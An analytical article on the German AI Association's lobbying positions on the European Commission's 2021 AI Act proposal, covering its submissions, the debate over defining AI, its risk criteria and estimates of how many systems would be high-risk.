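# The KI Bundesverband's positions on the European Commission's 2021 AI Act proposal

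## The association, its submissions and the Commission's draft

The KI Bundesverband (German AI Association) is a trade association of companies, mostly start-ups and small firms, that develop and apply artificial intelligence in Germany. Since early 2021 it has lobbied on European AI regulation, mainly the AI Act, which the European Commission proposed on 21 April 2021 and which became law in 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The Commission's proposal, COM(2021) 206 (the 2021 draft), would have banned a few uses of AI, set conditions for a longer list of "high-risk" uses and left most others alone. The association welcomed the idea of matching rules to risk, but objected to the breadth of the Commission's definition of AI, the number of uses counted as high-risk and the cost of compliance for small firms.

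### Members, money and spokespeople

In January 2021 the KI Bundesverband (German AI Association) said it had 250 member companies, most of them young technology firms. It counted over 400 small and medium-sized enterprises, start-ups and entrepreneurs in July 2023, and about 450 AI companies in January 2024. In March 2026 Robert Kilian, a board member, told the Bundestag that the association represented more than 650 companies and experts.

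These totals are not all counts of the same thing. The most exact figures are in the association's June 2026 entry in the Lobbyregister, the German register of lobbyists, under its full legal name, Bundesverband der Unternehmen der Künstlichen Intelligenz in Deutschland. On 31 May 2026 it had 635 members, of which 569 were companies or other organisations and 66 were individuals. The number of member organisations has a little more than doubled from the 250 companies of 2021, but the comparison is rough because elsewhere in the same 2021 document the association included "entrepreneurs" in the 250.

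For 2025 the association declared one full-time post for lobbying and lobbying costs of between €70,001 and €80,000. These costs equalled roughly two fifths of its income from membership fees, which was between €180,001 and €190,000. It declared no gifts and no public grants above €10,000. Five of its seven named lobbyists sit on its board. The operation is small, but the declared figures may understate it somewhat because staff of a wholly owned subsidiary also lobby for the association and have their own register entry. The association first registered in October 2023, so the register has no figures for 2021 and 2022, when the association issued its main texts on the draft.

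Kilian described the KI Bundesverband's members as providers and developers of AI systems who often have neither a large compliance budget nor a legal department.

Jörg Bienert and Daniel Abbou spoke for the association most often in this period. Bienert led it in 2021 and was still its president in July 2023. Abbou was its managing director when he testified to the Bundestag in 2022 and still holds that post. Rasmus Rothe now chairs the board.

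### The submissions

Four texts from 2021 and 2022 set out the association's position:

- January 2021: the German AI Association's *Position Paper on EU-Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which opens with a nine-point plan (the nine-point paper). Bienert signed it. It has no single addressee; he appeals to policymakers and European legislators in general. In March 2021 the KI Bundesverband issued a German version, also over his name.
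- 6 August 2021: the European AI Forum's *Feedback to the European Commission's regulation proposal on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) (the joint statement), addressed to the Commission. Seven national associations issued it together: the KI Bundesverband, Hub France IA, AI Austria, AI Cluster Bulgaria, Fundacja Digital Poland, AI4SI of Slovenia and CroAI of Croatia. It names no individual signatory.
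- 9 February 2022: a press release in which the German AI Association called on the European Parliament to act promptly on the draft. The person quoted is Nicole Formica-Schiller, a board member.
- 26 September 2022: written testimony for a hearing of the Bundestag's Committee on Digital Affairs, which Abbou (2022), in *Schriftliche Stellungnahme von Daniel Abbou*, submitted and signed as managing director.

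The nine-point paper is the fullest of the four, but it predates the Commission's draft. Bienert signed it three months before the draft was published, and the German version came out a month before. The association wrote it in response to the debate over the Commission's White Paper of February 2020, a discussion document on how the EU might promote AI and deal with its risks. The association had therefore not yet seen the legal text when it declared a general AI regulation unfeasible. The English version is safer to rely on, because the German reads like a translation of it and carries over at least one error. Where the English has "GDPR complaint", evidently a misprint for "compliant", the German version has the costs of a *Beschwerde*, a grievance, under the EU's data protection law.

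The joint statement does respond to the draft. It is dated the day the Commission's consultation closed, a deadline that the BVDW, another German digital-industry association, mentioned in its own reply of 6 August 2021. All seven associations endorsed every demand in the statement, and the text does not show which of them wanted what. Abbou's testimony a year later helps a little, because he repeated three of the complaints in the KI Bundesverband's own name: that the definition of AI took in almost all software, that the draft's demand for representative and error-free data sets was unrealistic, and that the draft did not ensure uniform audits across member states. He did not repeat the demands on test environments for start-ups or on biometric surveillance, and how much weight the association gave them is unknown.

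The association published a long position paper in July 2023 for the final negotiations on the AI Act between Parliament, Council and Commission. In January 2024, with the German government's consent in doubt, it still criticised the Act's definition of AI but asked whether letting the Act fail might do more damage. It sent the German economics ministry a four-page statement on national implementation in March 2024. On 13 March 2026 it commented on the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that the Commission had proposed in November 2025.

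In *Statement by Daniel Abbou on the AI Act*, the association's English version of the testimony, Abbou (2022) doubted that young and small firms could pay for the assessments in the draft, whether they did the work themselves or hired outsiders. He wrote that the association had already made this point in its statement on the Commission's proposal. The joint statement of August 2021 is the obvious candidate for that earlier statement, but it has no passage on what assessments cost. The closest passage is a complaint about clarity, that SMEs will find it hard to assess AI products without guidelines.

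The other texts fit no better. In the nine-point paper, the association argued that regulation weighs more heavily on small firms than on large ones, but the paper predates the draft and does not discuss the assessments the draft would require. In the press release of February 2022, the association approved of a parliamentary report that had warned against the burden of mandatory conformity assessments. The press release is similar in substance, but it is not a statement on the Commission's proposal.

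Web searches found no separate statement by the association on the 2021 draft and no reply from it to the Commission's 2020 consultation on the White Paper, but they did not cover the Commission's feedback portal, which may hold either. Abbou may have meant a separately filed text, or he may have misremembered what the seven associations wrote. His references are not always exact. For example, he places the draft's list of AI techniques in Annex 3, when it is in Annex I. Unless an earlier text surfaces, the earliest confirmed date for the affordability argument is September 2022, seventeen months after the Commission published its draft.

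### How the 2021 draft worked

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* sorts AI systems by the harm that their use could do. A summary in the criminal-law journal eucrim, *Commission Proposes Artificial Intelligence Act*, has examples for each of the four levels:

| Level of risk | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring by governments | Ban |
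| High | AI in critical infrastructure or border control | Strict requirements before sale |
| Limited | Chatbots | Duty to be transparent |
| Minimal | Spam filters | No new duties |

The levels can overlap. A chatbot that screens job applicants, for example, would have to meet the high-risk requirements and also make clear to applicants that they were dealing with a machine.

Most of the dispute between the association and the Commission concerns the second level, high-risk systems, which the draft allows on the market only if they meet set requirements. Article 6 sets out two ways a system can be classed as high-risk. The first is based on existing product law and has two conditions, which Burri and von Bothmer (2021) explain in *The New EU Legislation on Artificial Intelligence*, a primer dated the day the draft appeared. The AI must be a product, or part of a product, covered by one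 of the EU safety laws listed in Annex II, and that law must already require an outside body to check the product. The Commission's examples of products covered by such laws are machinery, medical devices and toys. The second way is through Annex III, a list of stand-alone uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, that count as high-risk whether or not any product law covers them. Burri and von Bothmer thought the resulting definition of high risk was "rather broad", which is in effect the complaint Abbou later made.

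The draft would not have applied directly to cars and aircraft, which EU law regulates under an older system of detailed technical rules. Instead, the Commission would have had to take the draft's requirements into account when it next wrote rules under that system.

The main duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A ten-person start-up that sells hiring software to a large bank is therefore the provider, and the bank, as user, has a much lighter set of duties. Before selling a high-risk system the provider must:

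- identify and reduce its risks, and keep doing so over the system's life;
- meet quality standards for the data used to train and test it;
- write technical documentation and build in automatic record-keeping;
- give users adequate instructions and make human oversight possible;
- reach a suitable level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

The provider must also run a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for showing that it continues to comply. After the sale, it must monitor how the AI system performs and report serious incidents.

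A conformity assessment is a check, before a system is sold, that it meets these requirements. Under the draft, either the provider examines its own quality management system and documentation and declares that they comply, or a notified body, an independent organisation authorised by the state, examines them. Which kind applies depends largely on why the system is classed as high-risk. Providers assess almost all Annex III systems themselves, but providers of biometric identification systems may do so only if they fully apply recognised technical standards. For AI in products, the check becomes part of the existing procedure under the product's own safety law. The start-up with the hiring software would therefore have assessed itself, while a firm whose software analyses X-rays would usually have needed a notified body, as medical device law already required.

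The draft also provides for regulatory sandboxes, which are controlled settings where a firm develops and tests a new system for a limited time, under a public authority's supervision, before putting it on the market. The Commission presented sandboxes as a way to support innovation and grouped them with its measures to reduce the burden on SMEs and start-ups.

### The Commission's case for one law

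In the nine-point paper, the association had asked legislators to work through the laws that already govern each industry and write new rules only for uses those laws don't cover. The Commission instead chose a "horizontal" law, meaning one set of rules for all sectors, and gave its reasons in the explanatory memorandum at the front of the draft.

The Commission's first reason for proposing EU-wide rules was the single market. Some member states were already considering AI rules of their own, and the Commission expected these to create different requirements for the same product in different countries and leave firms unsure which rules applied to them. It argued that member states could not solve the problem separately because AI can be part of any product or service that crosses borders. For the same reason, it chose a regulation, which applies directly in every member state and so gives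 them all the same bans, high-risk classes and definition of AI.

This argument only partly answers the association. It supports making the rules European, but the safety laws for machinery and medical devices are European too. The EU could have prevented differing national rules by amending those laws one at a time, which is close to what the association wanted. The Commission considered a sector-by-sector approach in its impact assessment, but preferred a horizontal law limited to high-risk systems, with voluntary codes of conduct for the rest.

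The memorandum's stronger argument is that the draft's requirements on data, documentation, transparency, human oversight and accuracy dealt with risks to safety and fundamental rights that existing laws did not cover. Product safety law does little for someone treated unfairly by a hiring or credit-scoring program, since no physical product is involved. Anti-discrimination and data protection laws do apply to such cases, and the Commission said its draft would complement them with duties that begin while a system is still being developed. The association had conceded that existing law might be missing or inadequate for some new uses, such as face recognition. The two sides disagreed about how large the gaps were and whether filling them required a general law.

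The Commission also maintained that a horizontal law need not be burdensome. It described its approach as "limited to the minimum necessary requirements", with significant burdens only for systems likely to pose high risks. It planned to build the new checks into existing product procedures so that manufacturers would not have to go through two separate procedures, and it judged the remaining costs proportionate to the benefits.

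A law of this design has to settle what counts as AI, which sector laws can mostly leave open. Under the 2021 draft, a firm first had to know whether its software was AI, whereas a medical device regulator needs to know whether something is a medical device and can then examine whatever software is inside it.

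## Can a law define and regulate AI as such?

### The association's case against a general law

In the nine-point paper, the German AI Association opposed any general AI law, partly because it is difficult to decide what counts as AI. It expected AI to become a commodity that more and more programs would contain, in varying ways and amounts, and knew of no definition that clearly separated AI from older algorithms. An AI law would therefore leave the courts to decide which technologies the term covers. Developers rarely label their software as AI, so an outsider can hardly tell whether it contains AI without reading the code. The association concluded that legislators would have to review the code of every program, which is impossible, and that a law on AI would apply "without bounds to every digital process".

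The KI Bundesverband preferred regulation of the use case, meaning a particular application of AI in a particular setting, mainly through existing sector rules. The car industry, health care and aviation have established procedures for testing technical systems. For uses that such rules did not adequately cover, the association proposed eleven risk criteria.

The argument about code is weak, because an authority can enforce a law without inspecting everything the law might cover. Under the 2021 draft, providers had to determine themselves whether the law applied to their products, and the Commission expected authorities to see source code only where they needed it to check compliance. The association's own scheme would also have required some inspection, because its criteria include whether a model keeps learning and how explainable it is.

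The argument about courts is stronger. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants could escape the high-risk duties by persuading a court that the software is not AI, so it has good reason to dispute the definition. If the law covered all hiring software, the company would gain nothing by doing so.

The draft's exception for cars and aircraft was in Article 2(2), which listed eight existing EU laws and also covered farm vehicles, railways and ships' equipment. Only one article of the draft would have applied to high-risk AI in products under those laws, and it required the Commission to review the Act from time to time. Cars and aircraft, two of the association's three examples, were therefore hardly in dispute. The disagreement was about products such as medical devices, and about uses such as recruitment, which have no product-approval procedure to update.

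The KI Bundesverband still preferred sector rules after it stopped opposing a general law. *Towards the finish line* (2023), its paper for the final negotiations, asked legislators to remove from Annex III every use that other laws already regulate. Its two examples were the EU's vehicle safety regulation and its medical devices regulation. But deleting entries from Annex III would have changed nothing for either, because the vehicle regulation was one of the eight laws in Article 2(2) and AI in medical devices counted as high-risk through Annex II.

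### The Commission's definition

In its *Explanatory Memorandum*, the European Commission promised a "single future-proof definition of AI" for all sectors and said it had tried to favour no particular technology. It wrote a description of what AI software does, which was meant to last, and added a list of techniques to give firms certainty. It could update the list without a new law. The Commission reported that most of those who commented on how to define AI in its 2020 consultation wanted a narrow definition.

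Article 3(1) of the draft set two conditions. The software had to use at least one technique from Annex I, and it had to be able, for objectives set by people, to generate outputs "such as content, predictions, recommendations, or decisions" that influence its surroundings. Annex I listed three groups of techniques:

- machine learning, in which software derives its behaviour from data;
- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, in which software draws conclusions from encoded facts and rules, as in the "expert systems" that imitate a specialist's reasoning;
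- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation (a way of revising probabilities as data come in), and search and optimisation methods.

The condition about outputs excludes very little, because most useful software produces something that could count as a prediction or a decision. The scope of the law therefore depended on Annex I, where "statistical approaches" could, read literally, include taking an average. Ebers, Hoch and colleagues concluded in their legal critique *The European Commission's Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that the definition covered almost every computer program. In comments that the Council of the European Union circulated as *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), the Danish government objected that the definition covered common statistical systems that had existed for decades. Denmark also doubted that the Commission should be able to change such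 a basic part of the law by amending an annex.

However, a broad definition need not mean broad regulation. Renda and Engler (2023), in *What's in a name?*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CEPS, pointed out that most duties applied only to high-risk systems, which the Commission put at less than 10 per cent of all AI systems. This largely answers the association's fear that the law's scope would be unlimited.

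Renda and Engler also thought a narrow definition would create uncertainty of its own. Many products combine machine learning with hand-written rules, and their makers would have to work out which parts the law covered. They proposed keeping the definition broad and having a new EU AI Office decide with each sector's regulators which techniques and applications counted as high-risk in that sector. That would have given the association some of the sector-specific treatment it wanted, but within a general law.

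### Narrower, but also wider

In the joint statement, the European AI Forum called for a definition that covered "only real AI applications". In the same paragraph, it demanded that the bans and duties extend to "measures having equivalent effect", because a firm could otherwise avoid the law by using a technique outside the definition for a banned or high-risk purpose.

The equivalent-effect demand almost certainly came from AI Austria, one of the seven signatories, whose own submission makes it in nearly identical wording under the heading "Same effect same regulation". The joint statement's passage on biometric surveillance matches that submission just as closely. AI Austria objected that the draft made everything depend on whether a system used certain techniques, but it did not ask for a narrower definition.

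Whether the two demands conflict depends on the purpose of the narrower definition. Under a narrow definition, a program that ranks job applicants by fixed points for degrees and years of experience is not AI. But it does the same job as a high-risk AI system, so an equivalent-effect rule would put it under the same duties. The same would happen with every banned or high-risk use, so a law that met both demands would have been at least as broad as the Commission's proposal for those uses. Other uses carried few duties under the proposal.

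The demands are logically consistent. Together they would mean regulating uses regardless of technique, which is close to what the association had wanted in January 2021. But they would have given no relief to makers of conventional software for hiring or lending, even though the purpose of narrowing the definition was to relieve conventional software.

Ebers and colleagues thought a wide definition of AI could be justified for the banned practices, since it makes little difference to people's rights whether a system that manipulates them uses machine learning or hand-written logic. The high-risk duties, in their view, respond to features of machine learning, such as opacity and dependence on data, that simpler programs have only in part or not at all. Their distinction between the two sets of rules would have removed much of the tension, but the joint statement asked for the equivalent-effect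 rule to cover "prohibitions and obligations" alike.

Renda and Engler would not have accepted the distinction either. They argued that a simple statistical formula is as opaque as a neural network to the person it affects if nobody explains it, and they cited examples of racial and gender bias in computer programs going back to the 1970s. Both sides have a point, depending on which high-risk duty is at issue. Rules on training data are meaningless for a program that has none, but a person turned down by a crude points system needs human oversight as much as one turned down by a neural network.

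The association itself may never have cared much about equivalent effect. Abbou did not mention it in his 2022 testimony, and in July 2023 the association was pressing for the law to exclude simple systems, with no provision for those that do the same job as AI.

### From the OECD's definition to the association's own

The association changed its preferred definition twice in ten months. Abbou complained in *Schriftliche Stellungnahme* (September 2022) that the draft covered all software using statistical or search and optimisation methods. He joined AI Sweden, the Swedish national centre for applied AI, in asking for the OECD's definition. He called that definition generally accepted, although he had opened the same section by saying that no generally accepted definition of AI existed.

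The OECD's definition was an odd choice for anyone who wanted a narrow law. Renda and Engler counted it among the "rather broad" ones. The European Parliament's position, adopted on 14 June 2023, used an OECD-based text with no list of techniques. It defined an AI system as a machine-based system, designed to work with "varying levels of autonomy", that could generate outputs such as predictions or decisions for explicit or implicit objectives.

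That same day the KI Bundesverband (2023) called the definition unsuitable for a law such as the AI Act, while acknowledging that it matched the OECD's. Bienert warned that it could cover nearly any advanced software, even rule-based spreadsheet programs. His concern was plausible, since the text did not require a system to learn or infer anything and set no minimum level of autonomy. The association did not explain why it had recommended the OECD's definition nine months earlier. Perhaps it had considered the OECD's wording narrow compared with Annex I and noticed how broad the wording was only once it stood in the law on its own.

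In July 2023 the association criticised the Commission's, Council's and Parliament's definitions for neglecting learning, modelling and reasoning, which it considered the key characteristics of AI. It proposed defining an AI system as one that uses a model "developed by a training process using external data" to analyse data and provide results that can support decisions. As a fallback, it suggested adding "trained by data" to Parliament's text.

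This test is much clearer than any of the official ones, but it has faults. It requires only training out of the three characteristics, so it would exclude an expert system that reasons from encoded rules. The phrase "support decision making" also awkwardly describes the results of a program that writes stories or makes pictures. The association further wanted a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law, to recognise that people cannot follow an AI system's exact decision process in a reasonable time. This was meant to exclude "simply trained systems", but it would have brought back the uncertainty that the training test removes, because someone would have to judge what counts as simple and how long is reasonable.

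The adopted Act has no annex listing AI techniques. Its definition keeps the phrase "varying levels of autonomy" and adds a requirement that the system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The Council had already based its December 2022 definition on inference. Under Recital 12, the definition should not cover systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons" to execute operations automatically. A system may adapt after its release but does not have to, so a model that never changes once trained can still be AI.

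### Three programs under three definitions

Three simple programs show how far these texts differ. One is a spreadsheet in which a bank employee has typed fixed rules, for example to refuse a loan if repayments would exceed 40 per cent of income. Another is a credit score based on logistic regression, a standard statistical method. It estimates the probability p that an applicant will default as

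p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ)),

where each x is a fact about the applicant, such as income, and the software has estimated the weights b from past loans. The last is a neural network that has learned from labelled photographs to recognise cars. The results for the adopted Act rely on the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025).

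| Program | 2021 draft | Association's 2023 wording | Adopted Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based spreadsheet | Arguably AI | Not AI | Not AI |
| Logistic regression credit score | AI | AI by the definition, probably not by the recital | Probably AI, but disputed |
| Neural-network image classifier | AI | AI | AI |

Under the 2021 draft, the spreadsheet counts as AI if its handful of typed rules is a "knowledge-based approach". If the sheet also averages an applicant's income over six months, it arguably uses a statistical approach as well. The association's wording excludes it because nobody has trained it on data. The adopted Act also excludes it, and the guidelines give standard spreadsheet software without AI functions as an example of software that is not AI.

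The line is less firm than that example suggests. The guidelines treat early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI, although people wrote those systems' rules, but later mention "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining the difference. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a legal commentary on the draft guidelines, found that the draft magnified recital 12's contradictions about human-written rules. A court could still have to decide whether an elaborate enough spreadsheet is AI.

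The credit score is the hardest case. Its weights come from data, so it meets the association's main test. But a bank employee can read the weights and see what each one does, which is presumably what the association meant by a simply trained system. The guidelines exclude systems that improve or speed up "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". Data Protection Report read the corresponding draft passage as suggesting that regression could fall out of scope. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties disagreed in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), arguing that the passage covers regression only as an aid to optimisation and that regression used for decisions about people remains within the Act.

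The ICCL's reading is better. The passage appears under a heading about mathematical optimisation, and the examples that follow are weather simulations and satellite bandwidth. The guidelines also exclude simple predictors, but a score that combines many facts about an applicant does more than the predictors they give as examples, which are mostly averages, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's mean.

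Credit scoring is on the Annex III list, so if the score is AI, the bank's supplier has the full set of high-risk duties. The car classifier is certainly AI, but labelling cars for a sales website, for example, carries no duties, and the European Commission expects that the "vast majority" of AI systems will carry none either. The guidelines are not binding. The Commission says that no exhaustive list of AI systems is possible, that each system needs its own assessment and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The association predicted in 2021 that the courts would have to draw the boundary, and the Commission now agrees.

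### What the adopted text conceded

The Act does not cover ordinary rule-based spreadsheets, the example Bienert gave, so the association got what it wanted on that point. Legislators also dropped the express reference to statistical approaches and put the whole definition in the main text, where the Commission cannot extend it on its own. They did not limit the law to systems trained on data, so logic- and knowledge-based systems can still count as AI.

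The adopted Act does not include AI Austria's equivalent-effect rule. It applies only to AI systems, so a bank that uses an AI score to refuse loans has duties under it, but a bank that makes the same decision with a spreadsheet does not. Renda and Engler had warned that a firm might train a model and then translate it into step-by-step code to escape a narrow law. This may not work under the adopted Act, because how a system was built matters under the guidelines, and people did not write the rules by themselves if a model first found them in data. The Act does not cover a system whose rules a firm wrote by hand.

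Others had made the same complaint, so the narrower text can't be credited to the KI Bundesverband alone. Bitkom (2021), the much larger German digital-industry association, called the draft's definition "extremely broad" two days before the joint statement. It asked the Commission to delete "statistical approaches" and "inference and deductive engines" from Annex I, a smaller change than the KI Bundesverband later sought. Under Bitkom's proposal, the logistic regression score would still have counted as AI, because logistic regression is a form of machine learning.

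The Bankenverband, the German banking association, went further. In its *Position Paper on the EU Regulatory Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, published after the Council had taken its position, it demanded the exclusion of linear models, established statistical methods and any algorithm without machine learning or self-optimisation. Logistic regression is usually classed as a linear model, so this would probably have taken the banks' ordinary credit scores out of the Act.

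## Which uses should be high-risk or banned

In the joint statement, the European AI Forum welcomed the Commission's plan to regulate AI by risk. The KI Bundesverband had similarly called for regulation proportional to the risk it aims to reduce in the nine-point paper. The association disagreed with the Commission about which uses are risky, and later about how many systems the high-risk rules would cover.

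### The eleven criteria

The German AI Association grouped its eleven risk criteria for new uses by the parts of a machine-learning system: the training data, the algorithm, the "inference data" the system processes once in service, and the prediction it produces. Most criteria have two possible answers. For example, a model that keeps learning is riskier than one trained once, and a decision the system enforces itself is riskier than a recommendation a person checks.

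The table applies the criteria to two invented systems. The first is a CV-screening tool, trained once on an employer's past hiring decisions, that uses a simple, readable model to rank applicants for a recruiter. The second is a factory camera that uses a neural network to check metal parts for scratches. The system retrains every night on new images and controls an arm that pushes faulty parts off the belt.

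| Group | Criterion | CV-screening tool | Factory camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Static or dynamic | Static | Dynamic (riskier) |
| Training data | Under control or open | Under control | Under control |
| Training data | Personal or machine data | Personal (riskier) | Machine |
| Algorithm | Static or dynamic | Static | Dynamic (riskier) |
| Algorithm | Transparent or black box | Transparent | Black box (riskier) |
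| Inference data | Volatility | Unclear | Low |
| Inference data | Under control or open | Open, as applicants write the CVs (riskier) | Under control |
| Inference data | Personal or machine data | Personal (riskier) | Machine |
| Prediction | Recommendation or decision | Recommendation | Decision (riskier) |
| Prediction | Data or physical impact | Data | Physical (riskier) |
| Prediction | Affects people or machines | People (riskier) | Machines |

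The camera has five riskier answers and the CV tool has four, so a simple count makes the camera the riskier system. If CVs count as volatile data, the two are tied. The association is very unlikely to have wanted either result, because it wrote that decisions affecting people's lives need closer monitoring than decisions affecting only machines or processes, and it gave quality control as an example of a decision about processes.

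But the paper assigns no weights to make the effect on people count more than the other criteria, and it sets no threshold above which a use is high-risk. The association recommended developing a "uniform, objective evaluation scheme" from the criteria, so it did not present them as a finished test. Such a scheme would have had to correct some double counting, since continuous learning and personal data each appear twice. It would also have needed more questions, because only the criterion about physical actions addresses how severe the harm could be, and none addresses how many people it could reach or whether anyone could undo it.

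The recruitment entry in Annex III, as quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *The EU Proposed Regulation on AI*, includes "screening or filtering applications". The CV tool is therefore high-risk, even though its model is simple and a recruiter makes the final decision. Annex III has no entry for quality control, so the high-risk duties don't apply to the camera.

Alexander Thamm GmbH, which contributed a case to the KI Bundesverband's July 2023 paper, was developing a sensor system that detects people near robots. The company expected the system to count as high-risk under the AI Act because machinery law would treat it as a protective device.

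### Should AI have to do better than people?

The association also wanted to limit how strict the rules could be. In the nine-point paper, it argued that a regulation "may not demand higher standards than what a human can achieve" at the same task. It added that a regulation should not require more proof, efficiency or freedom from bias than it would require of a human worker following a handbook. The second limit can be lower than the first, because a careful recruiter can achieve much more than the law demands of recruiters.

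By July 2023 the KI Bundesverband wanted to use the human standard to decide whether stricter rules should apply at all. The European Parliament wanted Annex III systems to count as high-risk only if they posed a "significant risk". The association welcomed the extra condition but called Parliament's definition of the term a tautology, and doubted that one threshold could suit both health care and finance. It proposed comparing each system with a person doing the same task, and applying stricter regulation only if the system's risk was higher.

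A good argument supports both versions. If a program reads X-rays more accurately than doctors, a law that keeps it off the market until it is nearly perfect leaves patients with the less accurate reading. The association's own example was driving, where it cited a German government ethics commission's finding that introducing automated driving could be an ethical imperative if it reduced harm.

The association also claimed that human error causes around 94 per cent of serious crashes, but the underlying study did not find this. The association took the figure from a web page of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety agency. Vice reported in *Famous Statistic Blaming Car Crashes on Human Error Is Wrong* that the page called the figure a "tragic fact" in a passage promoting automated vehicles.

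The number comes from a survey of 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007, which NHTSA summarised in a 2015 fact sheet. For each crash, investigators recorded a "critical reason", meaning the last failure before the crash became likely. They assigned it to the driver in 94 per cent of cases, and to the vehicle and the environment in about 2 per cent each. But NHTSA warned that the critical reason was "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash" (quoted in Streetsblog's *The 94% Error*, 2020). If a driver notices a pedestrian too late on a badly lit road, the critical reason can be the driver's error even though better lighting would have prevented the crash.

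In January 2022 Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the US transport safety board, called NHTSA's continuing use of the statistic "dangerous", according to Transport Topics' *NTSB’s Homendy Calls DOT’s Serious Crash Stat Misleading*. NHTSA removed it from its materials within days, as Streetsblog's *‘It Ain’t 94 Percent’* (2022) recounts. The association had repeated an official claim that was still online when it wrote, though the caveat was already public. Even a correct figure would have given its argument little support, because the share of crashes that involve human error does not show how often automated cars would crash. Comparing automated cars with human drivers requires crash rates per kilometre for both.

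The most serious objection to the benchmark is that a program can repeat the same error at every employer that uses it. Suppose a recruiter and a program each wrongly reject 10 per cent of suitable applicants. If five employers have separate recruiters whose errors are independent, the chance that all five reject a given suitable applicant is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If all five use the same program, and it always judges the same CV the same way, the chance is one in ten. Real recruiters share some prejudices, so the actual gap is smaller, but a shared program can still do more harm to particular people than separate recruiters with the same average error rate.

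The European Commission considered this problem in the impact assessment that accompanied the draft. Its criteria for high risk included a system's potential to scale and harm many people, and it noted that a small firm's software can reach millions.

The risk would also be difficult to measure. To claim the 2023 exemption, a firm would have to show that its system was no riskier than a person, which requires suitable test data, accuracy figures and records of how people perform. The high-risk rules require much of this work anyway. The firm would also have to decide whether to compare the system with the average worker or the best one, and check that a system with good overall results did not perform badly for particular groups, such as older applicants.

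Some tasks have no human standard for comparison. For example, no police officer can recognise every passer-by in a railway station, so human performance doesn't help decide how accurate a face recognition system should be or whether the police should have one.

### Too many uses, or the wrong ones?

In his 2022 testimony, Abbou complained that the high-risk class included applications with little risk. He wanted a use to count as high-risk only if it met several criteria together, and he objected that the draft included no weighing of risks against benefits. In July 2023 the KI Bundesverband still found Annex III too broad. The association called the blanket inclusion of areas such as education and employment excessive, and suggested narrowing the list to areas such as critical infrastructure and access to essential services.

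Removing employment from the high-risk list would have exempted the CV tool from the high-risk duties. This is hard to reconcile with the nine-point paper, in which the association had wanted closer monitoring of decisions that affect people's lives.

According to its impact assessment, the European Commission chose the uses on its list by screening a large pool, starting with 132 from a draft international standards report, and judging each by the likelihood and severity of harm. Its criteria included whether people could avoid the system, whether they were in a weak position, whether the outcome was reversible and whether existing law already protected them. It admitted that robust evidence of harm was scarce. It decided against starting from whole sectors because even a sensitive field like justice has low-risk uses, such as a court's document management system. It also considered letting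 each provider assess its own risk under general criteria, which is closer to what the nine-point paper proposed.

Abbou was right about benefits. The European Commission's explanatory memorandum opens with the good that AI could do, but all the criteria for the high-risk list concern harm or protection from it. The reason is that high-risk systems remain legal, and even a beneficial system may need checks. Doctors act on the results of an X-ray program, for example, which makes the program useful but also makes its errors dangerous. Benefits matter more in deciding whether to ban a system, and the Commission did consider them there. It rejected bans on predictive policing and on AI that allocates social security benefits, partly because such systems could be useful with safeguards.

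Checks can still deter useful products. In 2022, a health care start-up told Hub France IA and its partners that it was considering giving up its high-risk work, including a system to warn doctors of rising brain pressure, to concentrate on its products for the creative arts. Medical device law would have required an outside assessment of the system anyway, so the AI Act was only part of the problem.

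Other critics thought the list was too short. Ebers and colleagues pointed out that it omitted AI used in housing and in setting insurance premiums, as well as predictive policing aimed at areas rather than individuals.

Legislators moved in both directions. They kept employment and education in Annex III and added the pricing of life and health insurance, as well as systems meant to influence elections, an entry that *Annex III* limits to systems whose output people are directly exposed to. But they also added Article 6(3), under which a system on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm. To qualify, it must do at least one of the following:

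- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepare for an assessment that someone else will make.

The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate things such as their performance at work. The CV tool remains high-risk because ranking applicants is profiling. A program that only converts CVs to a standard format would probably be exempt. Under the adopted Act, a provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system.

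Article 6(3) addresses part of Abbou's complaint. Its criterion of how far a system influences a decision resembles the association's distinction between recommendations and decisions, but it includes no comparison with human performance. Article 7 does include benefits among the factors the Commission must consider before adding a use to Annex III.

### How many systems are high-risk?

The European Commission estimated in 2021 that "no more than 5% to 15%" of AI applications would be high-risk. It needed a figure to calculate the total cost of the law but had no count of real systems, so it reasoned that the share would be small because the rules were for exceptional circumstances. It acknowledged that legislators had not yet settled the list of high-risk uses. Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, noted that the Commission's supporting study assumed a 10 per cent share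 of AI investment but stated that the real proportion was unknown.

Hub France IA's *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022), a joint project led by the appliedAI Initiative in Munich, reported much higher figures. Between mid-October and mid-November 2022, it asked 113 start-ups in six countries which risk class their main product would fall into. It put the high-risk share at 33 to 50 per cent and concluded that a central assumption of the Commission's impact assessment "does not hold". The upper figure presumably includes firms that thought their product might be high-risk. In an interim count given to investors in a parallel survey, about 38 per cent were classed as high-risk and another 17 per cent as possibly high-risk.

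Bienert co-signed the foreword to the survey report, which lists the KI Bundesverband as a contributor, so the association was not a neutral party. The project's partners were mostly start-up centres and AI associations, several of which had been lobbying on the law.

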